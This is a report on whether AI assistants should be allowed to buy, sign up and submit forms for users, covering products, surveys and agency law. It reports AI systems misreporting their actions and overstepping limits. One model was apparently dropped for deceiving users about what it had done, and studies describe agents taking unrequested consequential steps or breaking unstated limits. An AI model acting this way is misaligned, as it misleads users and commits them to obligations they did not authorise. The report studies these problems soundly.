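# Whether AI assistants should be allowed to buy, sign up and submit forms on a user's behalf

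## What assistants can now buy, sign up for and submit

AI assistants are programs, most of them built on large language models, that carry out tasks for users. Until recently they mostly produced text, such as answers or lists of suggestions. Some can now also operate a web browser or a payment service to order groceries, book a class, open an account or send in an insurance form. Their makers and the press usually call these systems "AI agents". Because their actions can cost users money or create obligations in users' names, there is a question of whether to allow such actions, and on what conditions.

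### Transactional actions

This report concerns transactional actions, which are steps taken on the web to pay for something, enter an agreement, register or make a declaration in the user's name. Examples are buying a pair of shoes, accepting a year's gym contract, enrolling in a city programme, and stating on an insurance form that a building has sprinklers. Many transactional actions involve no immediate payment. A free trial that turns into a paid subscription after a month counts because the obligation starts at sign-up.

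Searching, comparing and filling a basket fall outside the definition. A user can abandon a full basket without owing the shop anything. Once the assistant presses the final button, another party holds a record it may rely on, such as an order to ship or a statement to check later. Whether the user can undo the step is a separate matter: many shops refund freely, while a false statement to an insurer can lead the insurer to reject a claim years later. OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for software developers, makes a similar distinction. It advises developers to have the assistant ask the user immediately before it confirms a financial transaction, submits anything or otherwise represents the user to a third party.

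The line between filling in a form and submitting it is less clear when the form asks for personal data. OpenAI counts typing sensitive data into a web form as transmitting it, even if nobody has pressed "submit". This is reasonable, because a page's scripts can send the contents of a field to the site's operator before the form is complete. A half-finished form may therefore disclose the user's data without committing the user to anything.

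### From instruction to receipt

Suppose a user asks an assistant to book a beginners' pottery class on a Saturday for under $60. The assistant has two parts: a language model that chooses the steps and a program, called a harness, that carries them out in a browser. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) describes the cycle. The harness takes a screenshot and passes it to the model. The model works out the next step in writing and returns an action, such as clicking at a certain point, typing text or scrolling. The harness performs the action and takes a new screenshot, and the cycle repeats until the model returns no further actions or needs something from the user. In OpenAI's current version, the model can return several actions at once.

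An assistant can also work from a web page's underlying structure, the document object model (DOM), which is a tree of headings, fields and buttons that a program can search. The model writes short scripts that inspect this tree and operate the page through it. OpenAI recommends this method for work with many repeated or conditional steps. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's discontinued browser (*ChatGPT Atlas retirement*), used a related method. OpenAI's help page *Publishers and Developers* says Atlas interpreted pages through the labels that screen readers use to describe buttons to blind people. A model working from pixels may click in the wrong spot, while one working from labels depends on the site's owner having labelled the buttons correctly.

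The assistant picks a class and fills in the fields, taking the user's name and email address from the instruction or from accounts the user has connected. It then presses the button, and the browser sends the details to the pottery studio's server, which checks them and accepts or declines the booking. If it accepts, the server has a payment company charge the card and records the class, price and terms in its database under the user's name, not the assistant's. The studio then holds a place for the user and expects to be paid.

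The server returns a confirmation page and usually sends an email, and the assistant reports back to the user. The studio's email is better evidence that a booking exists than the assistant's report, because the report can be false. In September 2026 OpenAI scrapped a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026).

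Assistants can make some purchases without using the merchant's web page. OpenAI's *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025) introduced the Agentic Commerce Protocol, a common format for orders that OpenAI developed with the payments company Stripe. ChatGPT sends the order details directly to the merchant's system. If the merchant accepts the order, it records the same commitment to buy as it would from a web form, takes payment through its usual processor and ships the goods.

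### The parties

A card purchase through an assistant involves five parties. The user gives the instruction, and the provider, such as OpenAI or Meta, supplies the assistant. The merchant sells the goods or service. The card issuer is the bank that gave the user the card and handles the user's disputes. The card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, connects issuers with merchants and writes the rules they follow. American Express is often both issuer and network. When an assistant submits a form that involves no payment, there is no issuer or network, and the recipient is a city office, an insurer or a landlord instead of a merchant.

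The provider is the only new party in this arrangement. Merchants, issuers and networks have decades of rules for dealing with one another and with cardholders, and those rules mostly treat a purchase as made by either the cardholder or a thief.

### Five degrees of delegation

The word "agent" is used for assistants whether users delegate a little to them or a lot. It is useful to distinguish five degrees of delegation, based on who takes the step that commits the user.

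| Degree | What the assistant does | What the user still does |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend | Searches, compares and suggests | Buys or submits unaided |
| Fill in, leave the last click | Prepares the basket or form | Checks it and presses the button |
| Submit after approval | Prepares the action, then submits it | Accepts that particular action beforehand |
| Submit within standing limits | Submits without asking each time | Sets limits in advance, such as an amount or a list of shops |
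| Act on an open-ended goal | Works out what to buy or submit, and when | States an aim, or relies on what the assistant has learned |

Users usually see more when they make the last click themselves than when they approve a submission by the assistant. To click, they usually have the merchant's own page on the screen, with its price and terms. To approve, they may be looking at the assistant's summary of that page, and may not notice a mistake in it. Standing limits are a larger change, because the user consents to a whole class of purchases without seeing any of them and may first learn of one from the receipt.

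Stripe's *Agentic commerce under the hood* instead ranks assistants by how little the user has to specify, using the example of buying a dress for a trip. At level 1 the shopper names the exact dress and the assistant buys it. At level 2 a description is enough, and at level 3 the assistant remembers the shopper's tastes. At level 4 the shopper sets a budget and leaves the rest to the assistant, and at level 5 a dress arrives weeks before the trip without any request. An assistant can therefore be at level 1 and already be spending money. In their annual letter of February 2026, reported by the trade publication Payments Dive, Stripe's founders, Patrick and John Collison, placed the industry "on the edge of levels 1 and 2". This much-cited remark describes how precisely shoppers still had to specify what they wanted, and leaves open whether they or their assistants placed the orders.

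One product can also combine several degrees of autonomy. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes an assistant that notices that a television the user bought a few weeks earlier now sells for $300 less. The assistant checks the shop's price-match policy on its own initiative, as it would under an open-ended goal, but takes the binding step of starting a refund request only after the user approves.

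### From Operator to ChatGPT Wallet

OpenAI's releases show the last step of a task moving from the user towards the assistant, with one reversal. On 23 January 2025, the company released Operator as a research preview for US subscribers to its Pro plan. Operator used its own browser, and OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) lists filling out forms and ordering groceries among its tasks. The user took over to log in or enter payment details. OpenAI trained the model to ask before submitting an order and to decline banking transactions. At launch, OpenAI was also working with the City of Stockton to make it easier to enrol in city programmes. It merged Operator into ChatGPT in July 2025.

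OpenAI launched Instant Checkout on 29 September 2025. Unlike Operator, which could try any shop's website, it worked only with merchants that had connected their systems, at first US sellers on the crafts marketplace Etsy. It sold one item at a time, and merchants paid OpenAI a small fee on each sale. The user tapped "Buy" inside the chat and confirmed the order, shipping and payment details. Because a human still had to click, The Stack's *OpenAI launches shopping inside ChatGPT* called it premature to speak of agentic commerce.

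OpenAI soon went back to recommending products. By March 2026 it had introduced a redesigned way to find and compare them, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026). Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure*, citing The Information, attributed the change to weak uptake. Melissa Bridgeford, whose company Wizard Commerce makes its own shopping assistants, told a conference panel that the reversal led early retail partners such as Walmart to pull out, as Kahn (2026) reported in *AI shopping agents are coming. No one is ready for them*.

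The June 2026 agreement between Visa and OpenAI was meant to let users set standing limits on an assistant's purchases. Users would cap its spending, restrict it to certain merchants and choose when it must ask for approval. Visa would handle fraud detection, refunds and chargebacks (reversals of card payments that a cardholder disputes). The agreement covered infrastructure for later products, and Axios noted that neither company yet knew what users would see.

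Two personal assistants drew wide attention that September. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, heavily promoted Muse, a free assistant for consumers, and has said Meta plans to fund it by taking a cut of transactions. On 29 September OpenAI responded with dots, as Forlini (2026) described in *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse*. A dot is an assistant inside ChatGPT that can act without a fresh instruction each time. Depending on which accounts the user connects, it can browse the web, send email and make purchases. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* recounts how the journalist Casey Newton tried one on paperwork. To help complete a form for an insurance broker, it found the lease, looked things up on city websites and searched budget papers. An insurer may rely on the statements in such a form.

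ChatGPT Wallet followed on 13 November 2026. OpenAI built it with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, and offered it first through dots to Pro subscribers in the United States (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026). The user approves every purchase with a security check such as a fingerprint. The card network then issues a payment token, a substitute that keeps the real card number from the assistant and the merchant. OpenAI takes no share of the sale for now, according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (2026).

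On 2 December, OpenAI opened dots to subscribers on its $20-a-month Plus plan; they had previously required a $100 plan. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that dots also became available in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland. Plus subscribers in the United States got Wallet the same day, and dots became able to sign in to websites through a password manager, according to *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026). The sign-in feature may matter as much as the payment feature, since so many forms require a login.

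ChatGPT Wallet falls under "submit after approval". *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) describes giving the assistant more control as OpenAI's eventual goal. Constantin reports that users would then set limits by amount, category or period. OpenAI was still planning this change in early December 2026.

### How many people use it

Far more people let an assistant advise them than let it pay. Visa's chief executive, Ryan McInerney, said in September 2026 that consumers were using AI to shop but were not yet handing it control of payments (PYMNTS, *Visa CEO Says AI Shopping Has Arrived but Agentic Payments Haven’t*, 2026). His caution deserves some weight because Visa handles a large share of the world's card payments and would profit if assistants made more of them, but his remarks predate Wallet by two months. Another Visa executive, Rubail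 Birwadker, told Axios in June that what people learn from language models influences more than one transaction in five, though "influence" is a loose measure.

Technical problems and company policies both limit what assistants can do. At the June panel, Matt Maher, who runs the technology research firm M7 Innovations, blamed security protocols, missing standards and retailers' policies. Some of these obstacles remain. Constantin notes that fraud-screening systems can mistake an assistant's legitimate purchase for fraud and decline it, and that Amazon blocks outside assistants from buying on its platform.

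The larger published figures measure audience size or interest rather than use. ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users and had nearly 100 million paying ones by the end of September 2026, but only paying users in the United States can use Wallet. Boston Consulting Group surveyed 2,532 people in 2025 and found about 81% inclined to use such shopping tools, Payments Dive reports. Most respondents had probably had little chance to try one, and Instant Checkout's short life suggests that interest can far exceed regular use.

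All these figures concern shopping. There is much less evidence about registrations, applications and declarations, in part because no company sees web forms the way a card network sees payments. OpenAI's LifeVal, an evaluation introduced in November 2026, includes booking classes and unsubscribing from email lists alongside ordering groceries. The company evidently regards such errands as ordinary work for a dot, but the test doesn't measure how many people have delegated them.

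## The arguments for and against letting assistants complete transactions

Few people object to an assistant searching for a pottery class, but there is disagreement about whether it should book one, which would leave the user owing the studio $60. Payment companies, consumer groups and researchers tend to argue about this step piecemeal, though most of their arguments fit into either a case for allowing it or a case against.

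### The two cases

The case for letting assistants complete transactions runs as follows:

1. People may delegate ordinary dealings to others, and using an assistant is one more way to do so.
2. Forms and checkouts take time, and some people cannot easily complete them.
3. An assistant can compare offers and cancel unwanted services more patiently than a person.
4. Its mistakes are rare, small or reversible enough for the benefits to outweigh them.

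Users should therefore be free to let assistants buy, sign up and submit forms for them.

The case against has a different starting point:

1. An act that binds a person needs that person's own decision at that moment.
2. An assistant can err, or a web page can mislead it, in ways its user cannot see.
3. The effort of paying protects people from spending they would regret.
4. Losses fall on the user, who can do least to prevent them.

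Assistants should therefore stop before the last step and leave it to the user.

The case for permission fails unless people have a right to delegate, delegation brings at least one real benefit, and mistakes stay at a tolerable level. The objections are independent, so each gives some reason for restriction even if the others are false. Only the objection that a person must decide at the moment of purchase would rule out delegation however good assistants became. Better assistants would weaken the objection about hidden errors, and generous refund rules would weaken the one about losses. A person could also support permission for groceries and restriction for loans.

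### What delegating the last step is worth

Much of the evidence about benefits comes from asking people what they would like to delegate, which is weaker than measuring the time they save. The consulting firm Accenture surveyed 25,590 consumers in 16 countries for *Talk to my AI agent* (Wright, Oteh and colleagues, 2026). It found that people were most open to delegating negotiation and the chores that follow a purchase, which take a lot of effort but have low emotional stakes. One interviewee in Hong Kong would let an assistant buy detergent and rice because buying them is "routine and boring", but wanted to choose hotel rooms and airline seats personally.

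*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) looked beyond shopping to nine areas of life. Each of its 289 participants, all US adults who had used AI before, judged one scenario per area from a pool of 45. They were more willing to delegate communication and travel than health or professional work. Those who expected to save money wanted more automation, while those who feared losing personal fulfilment wanted less. Among Accenture's types of purchase, however, travel came last when people considered letting an agent buy on its own. The comparison group may explain the difference, because booking a flight feels easier to delegate when compared with therapy than with an electricity contract.

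Mark Stockley, a cybersecurity specialist quoted in *Are You Ready to Let an AI Agent Shop for You?*, an article from AARP, the US organisation for older people, points out that AI agents do not get bored. This plausibly makes them better suited than people to tasks such as comparing forty insurance policies. But an assistant can compare all forty and fill in the form for the best one, leaving the user only to read and submit it. The benefits of search and comparison are therefore weak evidence for letting the assistant complete the transaction.

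Letting an assistant complete a transaction helps most when the user is absent or when small approvals pile up. Amazon's shopping assistant can buy an item once its price falls to a level the customer has chosen, according to ConsumerAffairs (2026). A customer who had to approve the order might be asleep and miss the price. Cancelling a service is another example, because the subscription keeps running if the assistant doesn't submit the cancellation.

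Someone who cannot easily use the final page of a transaction may otherwise have to give a relative their card, which has its own risks. This is probably the strongest argument for delegation. But a spoken approval step might meet that need while leaving the decision to the user, and research on pausing, conducted with blind and low-vision users, is directly relevant to designing one.

### Whether a purchase needs a decision at that moment

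Applied strictly, this requirement would rule out arrangements that people already use with little complaint. Employers let personal assistants book their flights, households let the electricity company collect each month's bill, whatever the amount, and subscriptions renew automatically. In each case, someone spends money without making a decision at the time. However, none of these arrangements is quite like using an AI assistant.

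A human personal assistant is the closest comparison to an AI assistant that completes transactions, since the job involves choosing as well as paying. An employer can ask for a hotel near the conference and accept the result. But the employer picked this person, has watched their judgement over months, and can dismiss or sue them. A good human assistant also knows which choices the employer would find odd, and asks about them first. An AI assistant cannot lose its job or pay damages, and a flaw in a widely used model can cause the same mistake for thousands of users.

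An assistant's provider may also have interests of its own, as Meta will if it takes a cut of Muse's transactions. The US consumer organisation Consumer Reports and Stanford's Digital Economy Lab are exploring agents that are "loyal by design", according to Consumer Reports' *What Happens When an AI Agent Works for You?*, which suggests that agents are not loyal by default. The public also seems to trust assistants less than human advisers. In June 2026, YouGov surveyed 2,080 UK adults for ACI Worldwide, which sells payments software. ACI's *Six in Ten UK Consumers Would Stop Using an AI Shopping Agent* reports that 19% trusted AI assistants to follow rules for everyday purchases, compared with 55% who trusted a human expert or adviser.

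Automatic bill payment shows that people can sensibly agree to pay an amount they do not yet know. But the customer chooses the payee and purpose when setting it up, and the bill comes from a contract the customer has already made, so the bank has nothing to choose. An assistant that pays the same water bill every month does much the same job. The comparison no longer holds once the assistant chooses what to buy or from whom, because it can then choose the wrong product or seller, which cannot happen with a direct debit.

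Consumers tend to favour automation over autonomy for AI agents, according to findings from the research firm Ipsos reported by the trade publication Practical Ecommerce. But they may not always know which one they have. In Consumer Reports' *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services 2025 Survey* (2026), 1% of US adults said they had used a financial service in which AI acted for them without following preset rules. Most of those who gave details described ordinary automation, such as overdraft protection or automatic transfers.

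Automatic renewal offers less support for delegation. The customer agrees once, and the company treats silence as continued consent, so payments can go on long after the customer has stopped wanting the service. A standing permission given to an assistant could become outdated in the same way. For example, an instruction to keep nappies in stock makes sense only until the child stops needing them. However, the company gains when a customer forgets a renewal, whereas an assistant could flag the unused subscription and cancel it, provided its provider does not profit from leaving it alone. Still, in McKinsey's *AI to browse but not to buy*, 47% of European respondents were uncomfortable letting AI manage recurring purchases automatically.

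These older arrangements refute the strict version of the requirement, but not a more modest version, that the user must have decided something reasonably specific beforehand. The vaguer that decision was, the more the result depends on the judgement and loyalty of whoever fills in the details. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) similarly distinguishes knowing what a user likes from being entitled to buy it. An assistant with a payment card and the instruction "keep me stocked" might correctly predict the user's favourite coffee and still have no good reason to order it today.

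A decision at the moment of purchase also leaves evidence. Monica Eaton, chief executive of Chargebacks911, told the business site TechRound that the payments industry "has always treated the click as the signal of intent". "Always" is an exaggeration, since direct debits don't require a click for each payment, and her company gains from concern about payment disputes because it sells help with them. But her example is hard to dismiss. In it, nobody steals the card, the merchant makes no mistake and the assistant follows its instructions, yet the customer still says "I didn't want that". A click would at least show that someone had accepted the purchase, though not that the customer had understood it. Without one, the parties need some other record of what the customer wanted.

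### Whether the effort of paying protects people

*Fewer Clicks, More Purchases* (Unal and Park, 2021) tests this idea using a retailer in Asia that removed some of the effort of buying when it introduced one-click ordering in January 2017. Customers who signed up could order without using a basket or re-entering their address and card details. The study compared 977 of them with similar customers from a pool of 17,229 who had not signed up. Over the next 12 months, the one-click customers increased their spending by 17.4% relative to the comparison group, ordering 5.1% more often and buying 6.2% more items per order.

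The journal version, *Fewer Clicks, More Purchases* (2023), uses 35 months of data instead of 32, and Lee (2023) gives its average increase as 28.5%. Both versions show a substantial rise, but the estimate changed enough between them to warrant some caution. Customers also chose whether to sign up. Matching can account for differences in age or past purchases, but it is harder to detect whether someone signed up because they expected to shop more. The paper's checks for such hidden differences did not overturn the result, so easier payment probably does raise spending.

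It is much less clear whether people regretted the extra purchases. Unal and Park found limited evidence of impulse buying in product returns and other data. One-click customers visited the website 18.5% more often and bought across a wider range of categories, which they interpret as greater engagement with the shop. A sceptic might reply that impulse buying could produce the same pattern, and people do keep things they regret buying. One retailer's records also cannot show whether customers spent more overall or moved their spending from its rivals.

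The effect ranged from almost nothing to 30%, and was larger among younger customers and those who had previously bought less. Research into whether the longer checkout protected anyone should focus on these customers.

This research is also hard to apply to assistants because customers who buy with one click still decide on each purchase themselves. The shop only spares them the typing, much as an assistant does when it asks the user to approve a purchase with a fingerprint. The finding therefore counts as much against ChatGPT Wallet's approval step, and against the one-click ordering that Amazon introduced in 1997, as against purchases without approval. Anyone who would forbid assistants to buy because of this finding would also need to explain why shops may keep their one-click buttons.

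Having the assistant also make the decision could increase spending, since a user who never sees the price can't object to it. It could also reduce spending, because one-click customers browsed more, while a user who sends an assistant to buy socks doesn't see the shoes they might also have bought. Unal and Park's data cannot show which effect would be larger.

The effort of completing a transaction can stop an impulsive midnight order of shoes, but it can just as easily stop a tired parent from finishing a school-meals application. Some companies also profit from it by making it hard to cancel. A spending cap or a delay on large purchases would target impulse buying more precisely.

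### What people say they want

Depending on the survey, from 7% to 85% of respondents would let an assistant buy for them. Visa's Trust Index of September 2026 is towards the lower end. The Harris Poll surveyed 2,065 US adults for it in late May and found that 72% had used an AI assistant but only 23% trusted generative AI to handle payments for them (Visa, 2026).

The same survey found that 61% would trust Visa to handle such transactions. In *Your AI Just Bought You a Couch. Are You Okay with That?* (2026), Jack Forestell, Visa's product chief, presents this as a jump in trust when Visa secures the payment. The comparison favors Visa, since one figure measures trust in a technology and the other measures trust in a company that has handled card payments for decades. Also, only about half the sample answered about each brand. The gap does not show that Visa's name on an assistant would persuade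 another 38% of Americans to let it pay.

Other surveys have found consumers far more willing. ConsumerAffairs reports that 69% of more than 2,000 US consumers would let AI buy something without their approval of the individual transaction. The marketing agency Croud commissioned that survey and published no detailed field dates or margin of error. Visa's earlier study, *Earning consumer trust in the age of agentic commerce* (2025), found that 62% would hand over tasks at checkout. By contrast, the research firm Gartner (2026) found that no more than 11% were willing to let AI make the purchase decision, even for household supplies and personal care.

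| Survey | Respondents | What they would accept | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wright and colleagues | 25,590 consumers in 16 countries | An agent that starts and completes purchases within set boundaries | 9% |
| Gartner | 322 US consumers, January 2026 | AI making the purchase decision, in lower-stakes categories | At most 11% |
| Visa | 2,065 US adults, May 2026 | Generative AI handling payments | 23% |
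| Consumer Reports | 4,073 US adults, autumn 2025 | An agent buying routine products without approval each time | About 24% |
| Visa | 3,700 online shoppers in the US, Australia and New Zealand, 2025 | Handing over cart and checkout tasks | 62% |
| ConsumerAffairs, on Croud's survey | More than 2,000 US consumers | AI buying something without approval of that purchase | 69% |

Much of the variation between survey results comes from how much control people were asked to give up. Accenture asked the same respondents about several levels of control, so differences between samples cannot explain its results. It found that 74% would have an agent carry out specific tasks, such as returning shoes or reordering a product. Only 32% would let it choose what to buy, provided they approved the choice before payment, and 9% would let it buy on its own. The 74% includes renewals and reorders, so many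 people may be comfortable with an agent spending money once they have said exactly what to buy. However, Accenture's grouping does not separate those tasks from errands that cost nothing.

The high figures often measure less than they seem to. Visa's checkout tasks in 2025 were adding items to a cart, entering shipping information and applying discounts, and did not include payment. In Croud's survey, someone who would let AI buy only toilet paper seems to count the same as someone who would let it buy a laptop.

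Some survey results also come from enthusiasts. Visa's 2025 respondents shopped online at least monthly, held a payment card and watched a video about AI-assisted shopping. PSE Consulting's much-quoted figure of 85% covers only people who already planned to use AI for their Christmas shopping, according to Financial IT's *AI Shopping Surges This Christmas As Consumers Show Rising Trust*. They made up 22% of the sample, which the marketing news site PPC Land gives as 2,000 UK online shoppers, so the willing group was about 19% of everyone surveyed.

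Survey results also depend on the answer options. A YouGov survey found 47% of Gen Z, people born between 1997 and 2012, "at least somewhat likely" to let agents buy for them. Yet EMARKETER's *AI agents gain traction in ecommerce, driven by Gen Zers and millennials* reports that 28% of likely adopters would need to approve a purchase of any amount. Practical Ecommerce reports that about 8% of US respondents to a survey by Omnisend, a marketing software company, were "fully comfortable" with AI completing a transaction. Responses also differ widely by age. In Ipsos's February 2026 survey of 1,500 US adults, 27% of Gen Z would let an agent choose and buy a product without approval, compared with 4% of Gen X and younger baby boomers.

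People's willingness to let an assistant buy without approval also depends on the product. Sataua (2026) reports in *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* that only 7% of US and UK fashion shoppers would allow it under conditions set in advance. In Accenture's survey, the figure for recurring services such as insurance and utilities was 12.5%. The figure for fashion may be lower because many people enjoy choosing clothes.

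The Consumer Reports survey has the most reliable sample, a random selection of US households with a margin of error of about two percentage points. In it, 64% of respondents said they were uncomfortable with an agent buying routine products without approval each time. Even this result calls for some caution, because the question came near the end of a survey about banks and insurers, after questions about errors and bias, and the fieldwork took place a year before Muse and dots drew wide attention.

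Fewer people have bought through an AI assistant than say they are open to it, partly because they have had little opportunity. The logistics company Radial found that 58% of consumers were open to ordering this way and 6% had done it, according to Chain Store Age. The payments company NMI found that 11% of 1,000 US adults had completed a purchase using AI, The Paypers reports. Forestell expects people to want reliable experience with purchases they approve before they let an assistant buy without approval, and 31% of Accenture's respondents said that trying low-cost, low-risk purchases would make them more comfortable. That month Mastercard introduced a virtual card that lets an agent buy without checking with the user each time, so data on actual use may soon supplement the surveys.

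Few people are willing to let assistants buy things without approval. That is a good reason to leave the option off by default, but not to forbid it to the minority who want it, unless their choices harm other people. People also want safeguards other than approval. When Consumer Reports asked what would make them more comfortable with AI agents making financial decisions, 45% chose approving each action beforehand, 44% chose full reimbursement for mistakes and 43% chose an easy way to undo them, while a quarter said nothing would.

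### Facts that decide the remaining premises

Whether mistakes are rare, small or reversible enough depends on all three properties together. As a rough rule, delegation pays off on average when:

*value of the time saved > added chance of a mistake × average loss the user cannot recover*

People also make mistakes when they shop, so the risk of delegating depends on how many more mistakes the assistant makes than the user would. Suppose an assistant saves ten minutes that the user values at $4, and a typical mistake costs $50 after refunds. Delegation breaks even if the assistant makes 8 more mistakes per 100 purchases than the user would. If the mistake is a false answer on an insurance form that costs the user $20,000, the break-even rate is 1 additional mistake per 5,000 forms. The same assistant could therefore be good enough for groceries but far from good enough for insurance. Grocery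 orders can still go wrong, and AARP recounts that an early version of Operator once spent $31 on a dozen eggs. Refund rights can reduce the cost of a mistake. Amazon, for example, allows 24 hours to cancel an automated order, which helps customers who read the notice in time.

The objection about hidden errors depends on how often assistants choose or submit the wrong thing, and how often users catch the mistake before it takes effect. An assistant's ability to compare many options is less useful if deceptive design or paid placement can steer its comparisons. The objection about losses depends on who must pay under card rules and consumer law, and on what each party could have done to prevent the loss. A provider can change the model and a merchant can change the page, but the user can change little beyond the instruction and the limits. The right to delegate ordinary dealings depends on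 which acts the law requires people to do themselves, and on how much an instruction as short as "book me a class" permits.

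## What a user authorises, and what cannot be handed over

An assistant told to "book me a class" must choose a studio, time, price and set of terms that the user didn't mention. The user may have permitted all of these choices and still not have wanted the result. Anyone judging a complaint about the booking needs to know both what the user allowed and what the user wanted.

### Authority and intent

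An assistant's authority is what the user has permitted it to do, which can differ from the user's intent because an instruction may state only part of what the user wants. Someone who asks an assistant to book a beginners' pottery class on a Saturday for under $60 has permitted it to book any class that fits, but may have been hoping for the one their neighbour attends.

The most developed account of authority comes from agency law, which deals with people who act for others, such as auctioneers and company buyers. The person who acts is called the agent, and the person they act for is the principal. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a summary of US law that courts often cite, defines an agent as having actual authority if, when acting, the agent reasonably believes from the principal's words or conduct that the principal wants them to take that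 step.

In agency law, authority goes beyond the literal instruction. Open Casebook's *Agency*, a law-school text, gives the example of someone told to drive a package across the country. The driver has express authority to make the delivery and implied authority for acts "necessary or incidental" to it, which include buying petrol but not a games console.

Lawyers developed these rules for human agents. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) noted that courts had yet to apply them to autonomous AI systems. Whether an assistant's order binds its user is a separate legal question, but the definition is still useful for judging what the user has authorised. Much of it depends on what a reasonable person in the agent's position would infer, so one can apply it to an assistant without deciding whether software has beliefs.

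What a user authorises can differ from what the user wants. Suppose a user asks an assistant to book a class but forgets to mention that they are never free in the mornings, and the assistant books Saturday at ten. A sensible human helper would have made the same booking, so the assistant had authority, even though the user did not want that class. An assistant can also act without authority when it correctly guesses what the user would like and buys it without permission.

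People seem to mind unrequested actions more than one might expect. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) studied students using a general-purpose AI agent and found that they objected to unauthorised action rather than incorrect output. Students are a narrow group, but the finding suggests that an assistant needs to do more than predict a user's preferences well.

Payment systems check whether a purchase is within set limits, not whether the user authorised or intended it, so a card with a $5,000 limit will pay for any purchase up to that amount. The law firm FBT Gibbons points out that an assistant's "technical permission envelope" can be wider than what the user thinks they allowed.

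*Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (Wagman, 2026) describes a family holiday that goes wrong within such limits. The parents ask an assistant to plan the trip for $5,000. It books non-refundable flights on the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach, then accepts a counter-offer from the airline's AI agent that quietly drops the checked bags. The parents had authorised every payment, and every merchant delivered exactly what the assistant ordered, but the trip was not the one they had asked for. Wagman writes that authorising an assistant to spend money does not authorise it to exercise judgement.

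"Authorised" here means what the payment company means by it, that the card was valid and the total stayed within budget. Under agency law, each booking would be judged separately. If the parents had named the weekend, the assistant had no authority to buy flights for another one, however much money was left. If they had said only "somewhere by the sea", the hotel is a poor guess at what they meant. The bags are harder to judge, because nobody had told the assistant whether it could bargain away part of the ticket.

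### Four bad outcomes

Four different things can have happened when a user says "I didn't want that". The pottery class illustrates each of them.

| Outcome | Example | What would establish it |
|---|---|---|
| No permission at all | The user asked for a list of classes and the assistant booked one | The instruction, which contains no request to book |
| Permission exceeded | The user set a limit of $60 and the class cost $75 | The limit and the receipt |
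| Permission kept, instruction misread | The user said "Saturday", meaning next week, and the assistant booked this week | The instruction, and what else the assistant could have known |
| Instruction followed, result regretted | The assistant booked the right class and the user found it dull | The instruction, and a booking that matches it |

FBT Gibbons divides disputed purchases into three groups: unauthorised, plainly authorised even if the user regrets them, and "misauthorized". The last group includes both exceeded limits and misread instructions, which are worth separating because they call for different precautions. Simple code can block a $75 booking when the user's limit is $60, but it can't detect that the user meant a different Saturday.

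It is not always clear whether an assistant has had bad luck or acted without permission. Under the American Law Institute's definition, an agent who unreasonably misreads an instruction has no authority for the action that follows. If the assistant had access to a calendar showing that the user had a wedding this Saturday, booking a class for that afternoon would look more like acting without permission than bad luck.

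A user who wants the money back has reason to say the assistant exceeded its permission, while a provider that doesn't want to pay has reason to say the user changed their mind. FBT Gibbons expects the parties to fight over how to classify the dispute. To settle it, someone would need the original instruction, the settings in force when the assistant acted, the steps it took, the terms on the merchant's page and the payment record. Different companies usually hold these records. If nobody kept the instruction, it can be impossible to tell whether the assistant misread it or the user changed their mind.

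Users report failures of all these kinds, though mostly in programming so far. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, searched 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents and found 6,623 descriptions of an agent handling a delegated task in a way its user had not expected. The agent ignored an explicit instruction in 13.0% of these, did work outside the task in 7.5%, and took a consequential step without asking in 4.2%. One user wanted an agent only to advise on a document, but it began rewriting sections.

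Those shares describe what people post about. When Mittal and colleagues showed 73 experienced users concrete examples of failures and asked which they had encountered, the answers were unrelated to the ranking on Reddit. The participants also rated the failures they considered most serious as the hardest to notice. Only 14 to 17 of them rated each kind of failure, but the pattern is worrying for purchases, because a user who does not notice a wrong booking cannot cancel it.

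### Why instructions are never complete

Davis Wright Tremaine illustrates express authority with an unusually detailed instruction to buy tickets. It specifies the band (Bon Jovi), the number of tickets, the day and time of the show, and a $400 limit, but not whether the two seats must be together, whether a resale site is acceptable, or whether the limit includes booking fees. Most people would want adjacent seats but would not think to say so.

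Some gaps in instructions exist because users are in a hurry or don't know enough to see what needs deciding. A first-time potter may not know that some classes use a wheel and others don't. Other gaps appear only once the task is under way. The parents could hardly have given instructions about the counter-offer before the airline's agent made it. Users would also save no time by closing every gap in advance, because writing out all the conditions for a $60 class takes longer than booking it.

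Legal scholars have treated discretion as part of delegation. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) compares authority to a specification in computer science, the document that tells programmers what to build, and notes that agents often have to act without a complete one. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) uses the example of a user who tells an AI agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform. The instruction specifies the goal precisely but almost nothing about how to reach it. The agent has to infer "in a reasonable manner" what the principal wants, as the Restatement puts it.

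Current assistants are much better at obeying stated limits than at inferring unstated ones. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave five language models 48 computing and office tasks, such as setting file permissions and writing a sales report. It ran each task with full instructions and then with parts of them vague or missing, for 20,160 runs across four harnesses.

With full instructions, the assistants completed 77.0% of runs and respected the limits in 98.7%. When the researchers left the limits out, the assistants completed 77.5% of runs but stayed within the unstated limits in only 4.7%, and every completed run broke at least one. When the limits were worded vaguely, the assistants respected them in 46.6% of runs.

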